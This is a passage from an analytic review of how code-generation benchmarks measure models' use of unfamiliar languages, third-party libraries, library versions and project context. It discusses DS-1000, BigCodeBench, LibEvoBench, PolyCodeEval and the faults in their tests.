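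Sharma and Chopra concede that a proper test would need an artificial language with controlled difficulty. Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Syntax Without Semantics* with PyLang, a small language they invented, which no model could have seen in training. It looks like JavaScript but has no `for` loops and almost no built-in functions, so tasks such as sorting have to be coded from scratch. The researchers tested models on 352 problems from Codeforces and MBPP.

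Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 87.5% of the problems in Python. In PyLang, it solved 16.5% when the prompt contained only the full specification, and 58.0% when the researchers added sample code and a warning about one unsupported way of accessing lists. Another model compared the programs in the cases where Claude succeeded in Python and failed in PyLang, and judged that Claude had used the same algorithm in both languages in 77% of them.

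The missing built-in functions make PyLang programs longer, which could account for some of the 29.5-point gap, but Sonnet's gap was still 28.2 points on problems that hardly need such functions. For this model, an unfamiliar language was a serious obstacle even when its syntax looked ordinary. Sonnet couldn't run its PyLang code before submitting it, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent that could run its code would have closed the gap.

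## Calling third-party libraries

Much everyday Python code calls third-party libraries, such as pandas for loading tables, NumPy for calculations and Matplotlib for drawing charts. HumanEval and MBPP don't test whether a model can use these libraries. In *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found that 155 of HumanEval's 164 problems and 794 of MBPP's 974 use no libraries, and that the rest use only standard-library modules such as `math` and `re`. Models score much lower on three later benchmarks that do test library use, but some of those failures come from unclear tasks and faulty tests.

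### What it takes to use a library

Suppose a program has to calculate the average temperature in each city from a list of readings. In plain Python, a solution could look like this:

```python
def mean_by_city(readings):
    groups = {}
    for city, temp in readings:
        groups.setdefault(city, []).append(temp)
    return {c: sum(t) / len(t) for c, t in groups.items()}
```

If the readings are in a pandas table, one line is enough:

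```python
def mean_by_city(readings):
    return readings.groupby("city")["temp"].mean()
```

To write the first version, a model has to work out a method: collect the readings for each city, then divide each sum by the count. In the second version pandas does all of that, and the difficulty lies in knowing pandas. This *library competence* has four parts:

1. Choosing a library. NumPy is good at arithmetic on arrays but has no simple way to group rows by city, so pandas is the better choice.
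2. Recalling its *API*, the functions, classes and parameters that it offers to other programs. The function is called `groupby` in pandas but `group_by` in Polars, a rival library.
3. Knowing how the functions behave. By default, pandas ignores missing temperatures and silently drops rows that have no city. With `["temp"]` the result is a single column, but with `[["temp"]]` it is a table.
4. Combining several calls. To chart the five warmest cities, the program has to group, average, sort, cut and plot, and each step must accept what the previous one returned.

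A model can have some of these abilities without the others. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models the full specification of every library function a task required, so they had nothing to recall. On one set of tasks, DeepSeek-V3 improved only from 30.0% to 39.0%. In one failure, a smaller model had the specification `where(cond, a, b)` in its prompt but called `where` with only the condition. In another, it passed raw input to a function that needed the library's own array type, although the prompt included the conversion function. All the models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier.

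### DS-1000: seven data-science libraries

*DS-1000* (Lai, Li et al., 2022) contains 1,000 problems built from 451 Stack Overflow questions. More than half cover pandas (291) or NumPy (220), and the rest cover Matplotlib, SciPy, scikit-learn, TensorFlow and PyTorch. The descriptions average 140 words, against 23 in HumanEval, because many retain the user's examples, error messages or broken code. The solutions average 3.6 lines. The prompt already contains the imports and the data, and the model fills in the missing code.

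A model may answer a popular question from memory. Lai and colleagues demonstrated this with 20 exercises from a NumPy collection that people had copied thousands of times on GitHub. The strongest Codex model of 2022 scored 72.5% on the originals, 50.8% after the researchers reworded them, and 23.6% after they changed the task without making it harder, for example by asking for the minimum instead of the maximum. In 36% of those cases, it still gave the answer to the original exercise.

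The researchers therefore altered 549 of the DS-1000 problems. They reworded 152, changed the task in 235 and made 162 harder. The other 451 keep the original question, so recall can help with almost half of the benchmark. But altering the problems had a smaller effect in DS-1000 than in the NumPy exercises. Codex lost 3.4 points on the reworded problems and 9.0 on those with a changed task of similar difficulty.

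The grader runs an average of 1.6 tests per problem. In 19.4% of the problems, it also searches the code for functions or keywords that must or must not appear. For example, one user wants an efficient solution, so a program with a `for` loop fails even if its output is correct. This check tests whether the model used the library as intended, which output alone can't show. Lai and colleagues reviewed a sample of the grader's decisions by hand and found that 1.8% of the accepted answers were wrong and 0.5% of the rejected answers were right.

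Codex scored 43.3% overall, with 30.1% on pandas and 57.0% on Matplotlib. Since the same model's score varied this much, a result for one library is a poor guide to another. (Lai and colleagues also fixed the library versions, because a call that works in one version may fail in the next.)

*DSCodeBench* (2025), a later data-science benchmark, criticizes DS-1000 for vague goals, irrelevant forum chatter and very short solutions. The chatter may be realistic, since people also write to models that way, but short solutions leave little room to test how well a model combines library calls.

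### ODEX: more libraries, shorter tasks

Wang and colleagues' ODEX has 945 problems, also mostly from Stack Overflow, with 439 in English, 252 in Russian, 164 in Japanese and 90 in Spanish. It uses 79 libraries, far more than DS-1000, but 48 of them are standard modules such as `os` and `datetime`. Pandas and NumPy account for about 60% of the third-party uses.

Most of the original answers were short snippets such as `x = np.zeros(5)`. Four computer science students turned each one into a function, listed the imports it needed and wrote an average of 1.8 tests per problem. Library code made the tests harder to write. A web request may get a different response each time, so the students simulated the response. They checked that random numbers fell within a permitted range, and they compared NumPy arrays with NumPy's `array_equal` because Python's `==` doesn't return a single true or false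 for arrays.

The benchmark also contains 440 problems that need no library. The strongest Codex model scored 47.2% on the English problems overall. In every language, all the Codex models scored lower on the problems that need libraries than on those that don't, by 4.3 to 38.6 points. The strongest model had the largest gaps, so general improvement had not closed them.

Codex could score below 10% on ODEX's Matplotlib and TensorFlow problems, yet it scored 57.0% and 53.4% on DS-1000's problems for those libraries. ODEX has only 22 problems with Matplotlib and six with TensorFlow, so chance may explain part of the difference, and the two benchmarks also use different prompts and tests. Neither benchmark reliably measures how well Codex could use Matplotlib.

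### BigCodeBench: several libraries at once

Zhuo and colleagues released BigCodeBench in June 2024. It has 1,140 tasks and covers 139 libraries, again including standard modules. According to *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026), a task involves 2.8 libraries on average, so combining calls matters much more than in ODEX.

Zhuo and colleagues started with short problems from ODEX and had GPT-4 expand them into longer tasks. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025), GPT-4 and 20 human experts then refined the tasks and their tests by running the code in a sandbox. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) reports that each task has an average of 5.6 tests, which cover about 99% of the code's branches, the alternative paths through a program.

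Many of the functions do more than return a value. If a function works with files, the test can create small files beforehand and check names or contents afterwards. If it draws a chart, the test can read the title, labels or plotted values from Matplotlib's chart object, so nobody has to judge the image by eye. For network calls, the test can substitute a *mock*, an object that imitates the real one and returns a prepared response.

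These methods can also reject correct code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), whose appendix audits all 1,140 tasks, gives several examples:

- A file test expects three different files to have the same name, which no file system allows.
- A chart test accepts only tick marks stored as integers, but Matplotlib normally stores them as decimals.
- Two mocks lack a status code, so a careful program that first checks whether the request succeeded would fail.
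- One test still uses a real web address, which now returns an error.

Each task comes in two versions. *Complete* gives the model the start of a function with a long, structured docstring that specifies inputs, outputs and, often, errors and examples. *Instruct* replaces the docstring with a brief request in ordinary language. BigCodeBench's official page describes Complete as a test of coding and Instruct as a test of whether models understand what people want. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that scores were on average 8.5% lower on Instruct.

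However, the shorter request also omits details, so a lower score doesn't prove that the model misunderstood anything. The tasks specify which libraries to import, as do those in DS-1000 and ODEX, so all three benchmarks barely test whether a model can choose a library.

### Scores since 2024

When BigCodeBench came out, the best models scored about 60% and people scored 97%. *Conv-to-Bench* (2026) reproduces the official scores of some smaller models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which scores 48.8% on BigCodeBench's Complete version and 40.4% on its Instruct version. It scored 88.4% on HumanEval in the comparison by Petrukha and colleagues. If half of someone's tasks resembled the Complete version and half resembled HumanEval, the HumanEval score would overstate the model's success rate on those tasks by about 20 points.

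*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) ran six models, most of them older, on all three benchmarks. It used only the ODEX problems that need imports, and it used the Instruct version of BigCodeBench.

| Model | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47.7% | 35.2% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3 | 42.7% | 42.2% | 45.5% |
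| GPT-3.5 | 36.6% | 35.8% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 34.2% | 33.2% | 40.9% |
| Granite 3B | 8.9% | 18.0% | 20.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.9% | 23.5% | 10.0% |

Scores for newer, larger models are scarce. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from June, lists BigCodeBench scores between 56.8% and 63.9% for three base models, though the finished versions may do better. On these scores, the best model is still 33 points below the human score, and the gap has hardly narrowed in two years.

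Results on BigCodeBench-Hard, a subset of 148 difficult tasks, are even harder to interpret. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) reports 24.3% to 32.4% for GPT-5, depending on prompt style. It calls the benchmark "BigCodeBench", but the percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 148, so they apparently refer to the Hard subset. *SpecCoder* (2026) reports 34% for a specially trained model with only 7 billion parameters.

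This small model is unlikely to be better at programming. The test set-up may affect the scores more than the model does. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the starting point for SpecCoder, scores 29% on the Hard subset in that paper, 20.3% on the official leaderboard and 18.2% with a plain prompt in the paper that tested GPT-5. On the full benchmark, the four small models in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), including Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, scored at most 23.8%. Scores from different papers are therefore weak evidence of progress.

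### What a failure means

A model can fail a library task because it doesn't know a function, misreads the instruction, or guesses wrong about something the task leaves open, or because the test is faulty. All four count as the same failure in the score.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues examined 200 failures from each benchmark by hand. They chose programs that had crashed in ways typical of library misuse, such as calling a missing function or passing the wrong type of data. Claude 3, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Granite 3B had generated the programs.

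| Cause of the crash | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake in following data or steps through the program | 57.1% | 42.4% | 34.2% |
| Mistake about what the library contains | 14.7% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Other mistake about data or logic | 8.5% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Task unclear about input or output | 1.1% | 36.9% | 34.1% |
| Test accepts only one of several valid approaches | 15.8% | 4.0% | 11.6% |
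| Error in the test | 2.8% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The first row includes programs that treat a single pandas column as a table, or a table as a single column. Such mistakes about how functions behave and fit together were several times as common as mistakes about what a library contains, so recall was not these models' main weakness. Functions that models invent are a separate problem.

The last three rows list faults in the benchmark. Together, these faults account for 52% of the crashes in BigCodeBench, 45% in ODEX and 20% in DS-1000. Unclear tasks caused hardly any of the DS-1000 crashes, despite the criticism in *DSCodeBench*. DS-1000's long, untidy questions often include sample data, which may clarify details that a shorter request would leave ambiguous.

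The shares apply only to this kind of crash. GPT-4's programs ran without crashing on 79.6% of the BigCodeBench tasks but passed the tests on only 46.0%, so most of its failures were programs that ran but did something the tests didn't expect.

A correct program can fail BigCodeBench's task 120 because the test contradicts the task description. The task involves a series of dates and describes both the start and end dates as inclusive. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten days, but the test subtracts one date from the other and expects nine. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, two models wrote programs that returned ten, and both failed. In task 258, the function has to read a constant called `DATA`, which the test file never defines, so no program can pass.

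The audit in that paper found at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, or 57%. The most common problem was an ambiguous task description, which it recorded 552 times. Language models flagged most of the problems, and the researchers compared only five of the models' judgments with those of a stronger model, so the total may be too high. But the audit independently found nine of ten faults that users had already reported on GitHub.

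Few of the tasks are impossible. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) found that the reference solution failed its own tests in only 26 tasks, about 2%. In the other tasks at least one program passes, but a model may have to guess how the test's author interpreted the task. Repeated attempts make a lucky guess more likely. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters each solved about 76% of the tasks at least once in 50 attempts. The figure barely changed with size, which suggests that more skill alone wouldn't have solved many of the remaining tasks. But the models belong to one family and could share gaps in knowledge.

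The benchmark therefore probably accounts for some of the 33-point gap between the best published score and the human one. The human score of 97% is evidence that it doesn't account for most of the gap, unless the people who took the test had unusually clear tasks or were better at guessing what the tasks meant. Testing the leading models of 2026 on the corrected tasks would give a better estimate.

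As with unfamiliar languages, changing one thing at a time can narrow down the cause of a single failure. If the model succeeds on Complete but not on Instruct, it can make the necessary calls, and the problem is in the request or in how the model interpreted it. If its original program passes after someone corrects the test, the error was in the test.

### Libraries outside Python

All three benchmarks cover only Python, and their tasks mostly require one function or a few lines. They don't test whether a model can use the JavaScript libraries that web developers use, or whether it can fit a library call into a large project.

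*DevBench* (2026) tests code completion in six languages and has a separate category for API use. The leading models scored between 33% and 38% in that category and between 40% and 44% overall. GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were among the weaker models in the comparison. The tasks are deliberately difficult, so these percentages are a poor guide to success in ordinary work, but API use was somewhat harder than the average task for models from 2026.

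## Library versions, private libraries and invented functions

A model that writes library code from memory needs that memory to match the version installed on the user's computer. DS-1000 and BigCodeBench make this fairly easy, because they use popular libraries in fixed versions. In other projects, the model's knowledge of a library can be outdated, missing or wrong.

Its memory is *outdated* if it fits a different version of the library. SciPy, a library for scientific computing, used to offer a function called `histogram`, which a release after 2023 removed:

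```python
scipy.histogram(data)    # works only in older versions of SciPy
numpy.histogram(data)    # the replacement
```

A model has no memory of a library it never saw in training, such as a *private library* that a company does not publish. A model can also misremember a library and use something that no version of it has ever contained, which researchers call a *library hallucination*.

Python gives the same kind of error for a function that has been removed from a library as for an invented one. Telling them apart requires a record of which functions each library version contained.

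### LibEvoBench: the history of each function

Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, compiled such a record for 29 versions of NumPy, SciPy and the machine-learning library PyTorch. They picked the versions that public projects most often specify, many of them several years old. For each version, they took the list of functions from the official documentation, then installed the library to check which functions it had and with which parameters. A function counts as present only if both sources confirm it. If it later disappears permanently from the documentation, it counts as removed, even if the code is still there.

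Functions that stayed the same in every version are *stable*, and those that someone added, removed or changed are *evolving*. Depending on the library, 33% to 71% of the functions are evolving. The benchmark has 124,426 questions in three tasks:

1. **API calling.** The model fills in a missing call in code from a real project. It gets the code alone, then also a description of the function without its name, then also the version number. In a further variant it gets the name and version and has to supply the parameters.
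2. **API identification.** The model names a function from its description and the module it belongs to.
3. **Signature recall.** The model lists all the parameters of a named function in a given version.

The 13 models answered in one step, without tools or extended reasoning. The grader compares each answer with the recorded name or parameters and never runs the code, so a different function that does the same job counts as wrong.

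| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2% | 68.9% |

To rank the models, the researchers take the harmonic mean of the stable score S and the evolving score E, 2SE/(S + E), which is high only if both are high. They then subtract half the standard deviation of E across versions and half the rate of outdated answers. GPT-5.4 has a mean of about 89 and loses 2.0 and 1.0 points to the two penalties, so it scores 86.0, the highest of any model.

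The gap between stable and evolving functions widened with newer library releases, even for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, whose training data ends after the last version tested. Describing the function raised scores on API calling by 10 to 20 points, but adding the version number had almost no effect. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the models are largely insensitive to library versions.

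The errors suggest a more complicated explanation. When a model chose the wrong function, it usually chose another real one or invented one, and only about 1% of answers or fewer named a function from a different version. Parameters from the wrong version were more common. In GPT-5.5's signatures for PyTorch functions that had changed, 6.3% of the parameters belonged to another version and 6.5% had never existed. The gap may also be widening because recently added functions appear only in the newer versions, and models have seen less code that uses them. The researchers attribute the decline to how much code for each version had accumulated by the time of training.

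### VersionExec: the same tasks with older libraries

*Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues, 2026) presents VersionExec, a benchmark that runs the code for 316 BigCodeBench tasks with both an older and a newer version of the libraries each task needs. The 13 libraries include pandas (1.3.5 and 2.0.3) and the charting library seaborn (0.9.0 and 0.13.2).

They tested three openly available models with different kinds of help. The table shows pass@1 for the two larger ones.

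| Help given | GPT-OSS-120B, old | GPT-OSS-120B, new | Kimi-K2.5, old | Kimi-K2.5, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 36.8% | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| Library name and version | 28.6% | 36.1% | 35.3% | 44.3% |
| Official documentation | 30.8% | 38.0% | 35.6% | 40.4% |
| Source code of the installed library | 33.0% | 39.1% | 37.7% | 46.3% |

In one task, the program has to plot a distribution with an old version of seaborn. GPT-OSS-120B received the official documentation but still called `histplot`, which that version doesn't have. With the installed library's source code in its prompt, it called the older `distplot` and passed. But the source-code method also has the model write a plan first, so the source code may not account for all of the improvement in scores.

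Models did worse with old library versions in VersionExec but worse with new ones in LibEvoBench. The two results are compatible because VersionExec's "new" versions had all come out by early 2024. Models probably know best the versions that are most common in their training data, which are neither the oldest nor the latest.

The absolute scores mean little because of how the tasks were selected. To keep only version-sensitive tasks, Le-Anh and colleagues dropped every task that GPT-5.4 passed in both settings. This also kept tasks that GPT-5.4 failed in both settings because the description was ambiguous or the test was wrong, and BigCodeBench has many of those. More than half of the recorded failures were programs that ran but returned something the test didn't accept, and no kind of help changed their number much.

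### When the documentation contradicts the model's memory

If a model's knowledge of a library is outdated, the obvious remedy is to put the current documentation in the prompt. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 270 changes to eight Python libraries, all released after December 2023. The 11 models, from the CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o mini families, had training data that ended by then. Each model had to write a short example that used the new or changed function, or the replacement for a removed one.

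When given only a sentence or two about the change, the models at least tried to follow it in 74.6% of their answers, and 42.6% of those answers ran. With the full documentation, the figures rose to 92.9% and 66.4%. The table shows where documentation helped GPT-4o mini, the best of the 11 models, by counting the examples that followed the change and ran.

| Kind of change | Total | Short notice | Notice and documentation | Also reasoning and self-checking |
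|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed or discouraged | 45 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Function changed | 128 | 94 | 87 | 96 |
| Function added | 97 | 34 | 68 | 79 |

Documentation doubled the successes with new functions but didn't help GPT-4o mini with changed ones, which it had already learned in an earlier form. This is some evidence that what a model has learned can interfere with its use of documentation, though the drop from 94 to 87 could also be chance.

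A few answers show the conflict plainly. NumPy 2.0 introduced a function called `unique_values`. Asked to use it, with the documentation in the prompt, GPT-4o mini called the older `unique` and turned the new name into a variable:

```python
unique_values = np.unique(array)
```

Such cases were rare once the models had all the available help. In 195 of 2,970 answers, the models didn't adopt the change. In another 781, they adopted it but the code didn't run. Almost half of those crashes were unrelated to the change, and wrong parameters accounted for another 27%. So these models had more trouble writing working code with the right function than adopting the change. All of them are small or old by 2026 standards, and Ashik and colleagues checked only that the examples ran, not that their results were correct.

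### Libraries the model has never seen

A model has no memory of a private library that could contradict the documentation, so documentation should work better there. Zhang and colleagues used two public libraries from June 2024 as stand-ins for private ones. NdonnxEval has 169 tasks for ndonnx, which builds machine-learning models in a standard exchange format. NumbaEval has 187 tasks for numba-cuda, which lets Python programs run on graphics processors. Annotators wrote the tasks by hand, with about nine tests each, and a typical task needs five to seven functions from the library.

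Measurements on three small models help explain why full specifications of the necessary functions weren't enough. On NdonnxEval, the specifications cut the share of library calls to nonexistent functions from 26.3% to 1.6%, but the models' programs still used only 47% of the functions the task required, up from 21%. Some tasks may have other valid solutions, so the ideal figure may be below 100%.

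A real system would also have to find the right pages. The best of three search methods found 23% of the necessary functions for ndonnx and 10% for numba-cuda. Irrelevant pages can also lower scores. When a simple search added numba-cuda documentation to HumanEval prompts, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score fell from 85.4% to 59.0%, because the model tried to use the library for problems that didn't need it.

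The researchers' alternative, PriCoder, trains the model on examples that the model writes itself:

1. The program picks one to five functions from the documentation, and the model writes a task and a solution that use them. If a function already appears in c accepted examples, its weight in the draw is 1/(c + 1)^0.7. A function with nine examples is therefore about a fifth as likely to come up as one with none.
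2. The model merges two or three finished examples into a new task that needs more functions at once.
3. The program discards any example whose code has invalid syntax or fails tests that the model wrote for it. A language model then rejects unrealistic tasks and solutions that don't do what the task asks.
4. The model trains on what is left, 20,000 examples for ndonnx or 6,000 for numba-cuda.

The table compares pass@1 after this training with the effect of complete specifications.

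| Test set and model | No help | Specifications | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NdonnxEval, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 20.4% | 38.1% | 48.2% | 55.4% |
| NdonnxEval, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 23.4% | 52.6% | 48.0% | 56.4% |
| NdonnxEval, Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 30.4% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| NumbaEval, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 10.6% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 28.7% |
| NumbaEval, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 16.0% | 25.0% | 35.6% | 38.2% |
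| NumbaEval, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 13.1% | 23.6% | 27.8% |

Training beat the specifications in five of six cases, and combining the two was best in all six. Without steps 2 and 3, when Qwen wrote examples from the documentation and was trained on all of them, it scored 33.0% on NdonnxEval instead of 48.0%.

Qwen's NumbaEval score more than doubled, while its HumanEval score fell from 85.4% to 84.0%. Someone who looked only at HumanEval would conclude that the training achieved nothing. But Zhang and colleagues trained only models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, and a leading model might benefit much more from the specifications alone.

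### Detecting invented functions

Invented libraries can be more dangerous than invented functions, because an attacker who notices that models often make up a particular package name can publish malicious code under it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues cite earlier research that found GPT-4 Turbo made up package names 4% of the time and CodeLlama 7B 26% of the time.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues examined how many hallucinations they could detect with *static analysis*, which checks a program without running it. They applied Mypy and Pyright, which check whether each value has a suitable type, to six models' answers on DS-1000, ODEX and BigCodeBench. They also built a grammar of permitted calls from the libraries' documentation. The methods detected 14% to 85% of the hallucinations, depending on the model and the benchmark.

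Their definition of a hallucination is broad, however, covering wrong data types as well as nonexistent libraries, functions and parameters. In practice, they counted every crash of certain kinds. When they checked a sample of crashes by hand, they found that the benchmarks themselves had caused many of them and that the tools were often right by accident.

| Share of sampled crashes | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
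|---|---|---|---|
| Mypy or Pyright flagged the program | 56.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| They flagged it for the right reason | 37.6% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| Static analysis could in principle detect the fault | 77.0% | 70.5% | 48.5% |

The tools miss some faults because they have too little information about the data. For example, NumPy's function for drawing random items accepts a list of single values but not a list of pairs such as `[(3, 3), (3, 4)]`. A type checker accepts both because both are lists.

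The researchers had o3-mini repair the failed programs, giving it each program and its errors. GPT-4's pass rate rose from 35.2% to 43.2% on ODEX but only from 46.0% to 47.2% on BigCodeBench. Adding the output of Mypy or Pyright brought no further gain on either benchmark. They conclude that hallucinations resist repair, but their measure, the share of hallucinations among the remaining errors, can't really show this. The share would stay the same if repair removed half of the hallucinations and half of the other errors. On DS-1000 the share did fall, from 8.1% to about 2% for GPT-4.

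The grammar can also stop a model from writing a nonexistent name. With this restriction, the 3-billion-parameter Granite model's hallucinations on DS-1000 fell from 10.4% to 6.7% of its answers. The model can still choose the wrong valid name, however, and its pass rate also fell, from 8.9% to 6.5%.

Without a library's version history, an outdated parameter can be mistaken for an invented one. The study lists `use_line_collection`, a parameter in a call to Matplotlib's `stem` function, as imaginary, but older versions of Matplotlib accepted it.

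### Does memory matter if an agent can look things up?

A coding agent that doesn't remember a parameter can look it up, as a programmer would. It can also read the installed source code, run its program and correct it after an error. LibEvoBench would then be testing recall of library details, which agents would hardly need.

Cipollone and colleagues reply that an agent still writes most calls from memory, hundreds of them in a long file, and looks something up only when it notices that it doesn't know. As evidence, they gave Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 API-calling questions about PyTorch. Every prompt named the required version, and the model could reason before answering. It never used the tool, although it got more than a fifth of the evolving functions wrong in the main experiment. But the set-up probably discouraged searching. They instructed the model to output only the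 missing code, and about 85% of the functions in the task had never changed. The model also couldn't run code, so it never saw an error that might have led it to check the documentation.

The best evidence that models can handle unfamiliar libraries comes from unfamiliar programming languages, where GPT-5.4 went from near-total failure to near-perfect scores once it could run code and build its own tools. Unfamiliar libraries should be easier, since the model already knows the language. VersionExec provides similar evidence on a smaller scale, with crashes from undefined names falling from 26 to 4 when the prompt included the installed source code.

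None of the five studies in this section tested a full agent that could read the documentation, run its code and revise it. Their results, mostly from models given a single attempt, show that models make mistakes when they rely on memory and that adding documentation to the prompt only partly fixes this. We don't know how often a current agent would still fail on the same tasks.

Whether an agent notices that it has written code for the wrong library version probably depends on how the library changed. A call to `scipy.histogram` crashes in a new version of SciPy, so an agent that runs the code will see the error and can fix it. But `RandomForestClassifier()` in scikit-learn runs in every version, and builds 10 decision trees in version 0.20 and 100 from version 0.22 on. An agent that remembers the wrong default gets no error, and will notice only if a test depends on the number of trees.

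## Functions that depend on the code around them

A project's helper functions and data formats usually exist nowhere else, so a model has to read them before it can use them. HumanEval and MBPP never require this. On a benchmark from 2026, GPT-5.4 wrote about half of the requested functions correctly from a description, and 72% when a search program added related code from the project. In other tests, models repair a whole project or write a complete program, but these tests have their own measurement problems.

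### One line that needs the rest of the class

Suppose a programmer working on an online shop asks a model to finish this class:

```python
class Cart:
    def __init__(self, region):
        self.region = region
        self.items = []          # pairs such as ("lamp", 2)

    def price(self, product):
        return PRICES[self.region][product]

    def total(self):
        """Return the total price of everything in the cart."""
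```

One line completes it:

```python
        return sum(self.price(p) * n for p, n in self.items)
```

The arithmetic is easier than in many HumanEval problems, but `total` is a context-dependent function. Writing it correctly requires knowing that the cart stores pairs of a product and a quantity in a list called `items`, and that `price` looks up the right price for the customer's region. A model given only the docstring might write `sum(item.price for item in self.items)`, which crashes because a pair has no `price` attribute. HumanEval's `has_close_elements` is self-contained, so it can be written without such information.

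A model can fail at `total` because the prompt left out the rest of the class, or because the model was given the class and used it incorrectly. Only the second failure shows a lack of skill, since a programmer couldn't guess the field names without the class either. To tell the two apart, a benchmark has to control how much of the surrounding code the prompt includes.

### Early tests, from 2023 and 2024

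Yu, Shen and colleagues (2023) collected 230 Python and 230 Java functions from open-source projects for *CoderEval*. They estimated that more than 70% of the functions in popular projects use something beyond the language's built-in features and standard library. That figure includes functions that only call third-party libraries, so the share that depends on the project's own code is smaller. The three models they tested, including ChatGPT, did substantially worse on functions with either kind of dependency than on self-contained ones.

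*ClassEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has 100 handwritten Python classes whose methods depend on one another. All 11 models tested did much worse on it than on HumanEval. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did best when they wrote the whole class at once, while the weaker models did better when they wrote one method at a time.

In *HumanEval Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a model solves a HumanEval problem and then a harder one that has to reuse the first solution. After writing `has_close_elements`, for example, it might have to find which of several lists contain two close numbers. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 96.2% on HumanEval and 76.2% on HumanEval Pro. Failures on the original problems can explain only about four of the 20 points. The rest could come from trouble reusing code or from the added difficulty of the new problems. The model also doesn't have to search for the code it needs, because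 it has just written it.

### PolyCodeEval: the same projects at three sizes

These benchmarks used different code for each kind of task, so a lower score on one kind could mean that its code was harder. For *PolyCodeEval*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) created function, file and whole-project tasks from the same 58 working open-source projects (13 in Python, 12 in Go and 11 each in Java, JavaScript and C++) by removing part or all of the code.

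| Task | Number | Average length of the missing code |
|---|---|---|
| Write one function | 2,324 | 29 lines |
| Write one file | 150 | 898 lines |
| Write the whole project | 58, in two versions | 2,464 lines |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the task descriptions from the original code, and three models checked them. Three of the researchers revised the descriptions that got low ratings. A program grades each function or file by putting it back into the original project, building the project and running every test that involves the new code. The answer counts as correct only if all those tests pass. For whole projects, the tests check visible behaviour, such as the output of a command.

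GPT-5.4 attempted the function tasks both alone and with RepoCoder, a method from 2023. Alone, it received the signature, a description and some details of the inputs, outputs and interfaces. RepoCoder also searches the project for related code, has the model draft the function, and uses the draft to search again. RepoCoder raised the share of correct functions from 48.8% to 71.7%, the best result of any combination of model and method, though the ranking of methods varied by model and language.

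| GPT-5.4 | Built, alone | Built, with related code | Correct, alone | Correct, with related code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 56.0% | 81.7% | 52.4% | 78.5% |
| Go | 62.7% | 95.5% | 46.6% | 72.2% |
| Java | 45.3% | 76.5% | 33.3% | 65.4% |
| JavaScript | 79.9% | 91.1% | 55.0% | 77.3% |
| Python | 71.4% | 75.0% | 42.5% | 42.1% |
| All | 63.5% | 85.4% | 48.8% | 71.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer build failures. Without related code, 36.5% of GPT-5.4's functions didn't build, and another 14.7% built but failed a test. With related code, those shares fell to 14.6% and 13.7%. So a good part of the low score without context was due to missing information. The 71.7% pass rate with related code is the better measure of skill, although some of the remaining failures may be cases where the search missed the right code.

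Python is the exception. Related code didn't help GPT-5.4 there, and the other two models gained only 4 to 10 points. Even with related code, GPT-5.4 scored at least 23 points lower in Python than in any other language, although models usually do well in Python on function-level benchmarks. The study doesn't explain this. As in McEval, each language has its own tasks, so the Python tasks may be harder or have stricter tests.

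Searching for related code also raised the cost of the 2,324 functions from $46 to $370, or from about 2 cents to 16 cents each. With another search method, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score in Java fell from 33.3% to 3.8%, because fewer than 5% of its functions built successfully. A drop that large looks more like a fault in how the method assembled the code than a misunderstanding of it, but Yang and colleagues don't explain why so few built.

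### Files and whole projects

For the file tasks, the models either wrote the file directly from the prompt or worked as agents with access to the project. GPT-5.4 wrote 55.3% of the files correctly by itself and 76.7% as OpenAI's Codex agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better as an agent, writing 57.3% correctly by itself and 56.7% in Claude Code.

The researchers found that Claude Code crashed or exceeded the ten-minute limit in 20 of the 150 tasks, sometimes after long rounds of exploring and editing. In other tasks, it stopped before writing all the methods. It also called methods that didn't exist, confused parameter types and misread what the project's functions returned, even though it could have looked these things up. Without the 20 tasks that crashed or timed out, its score rises to about 65%, still well below Codex's.

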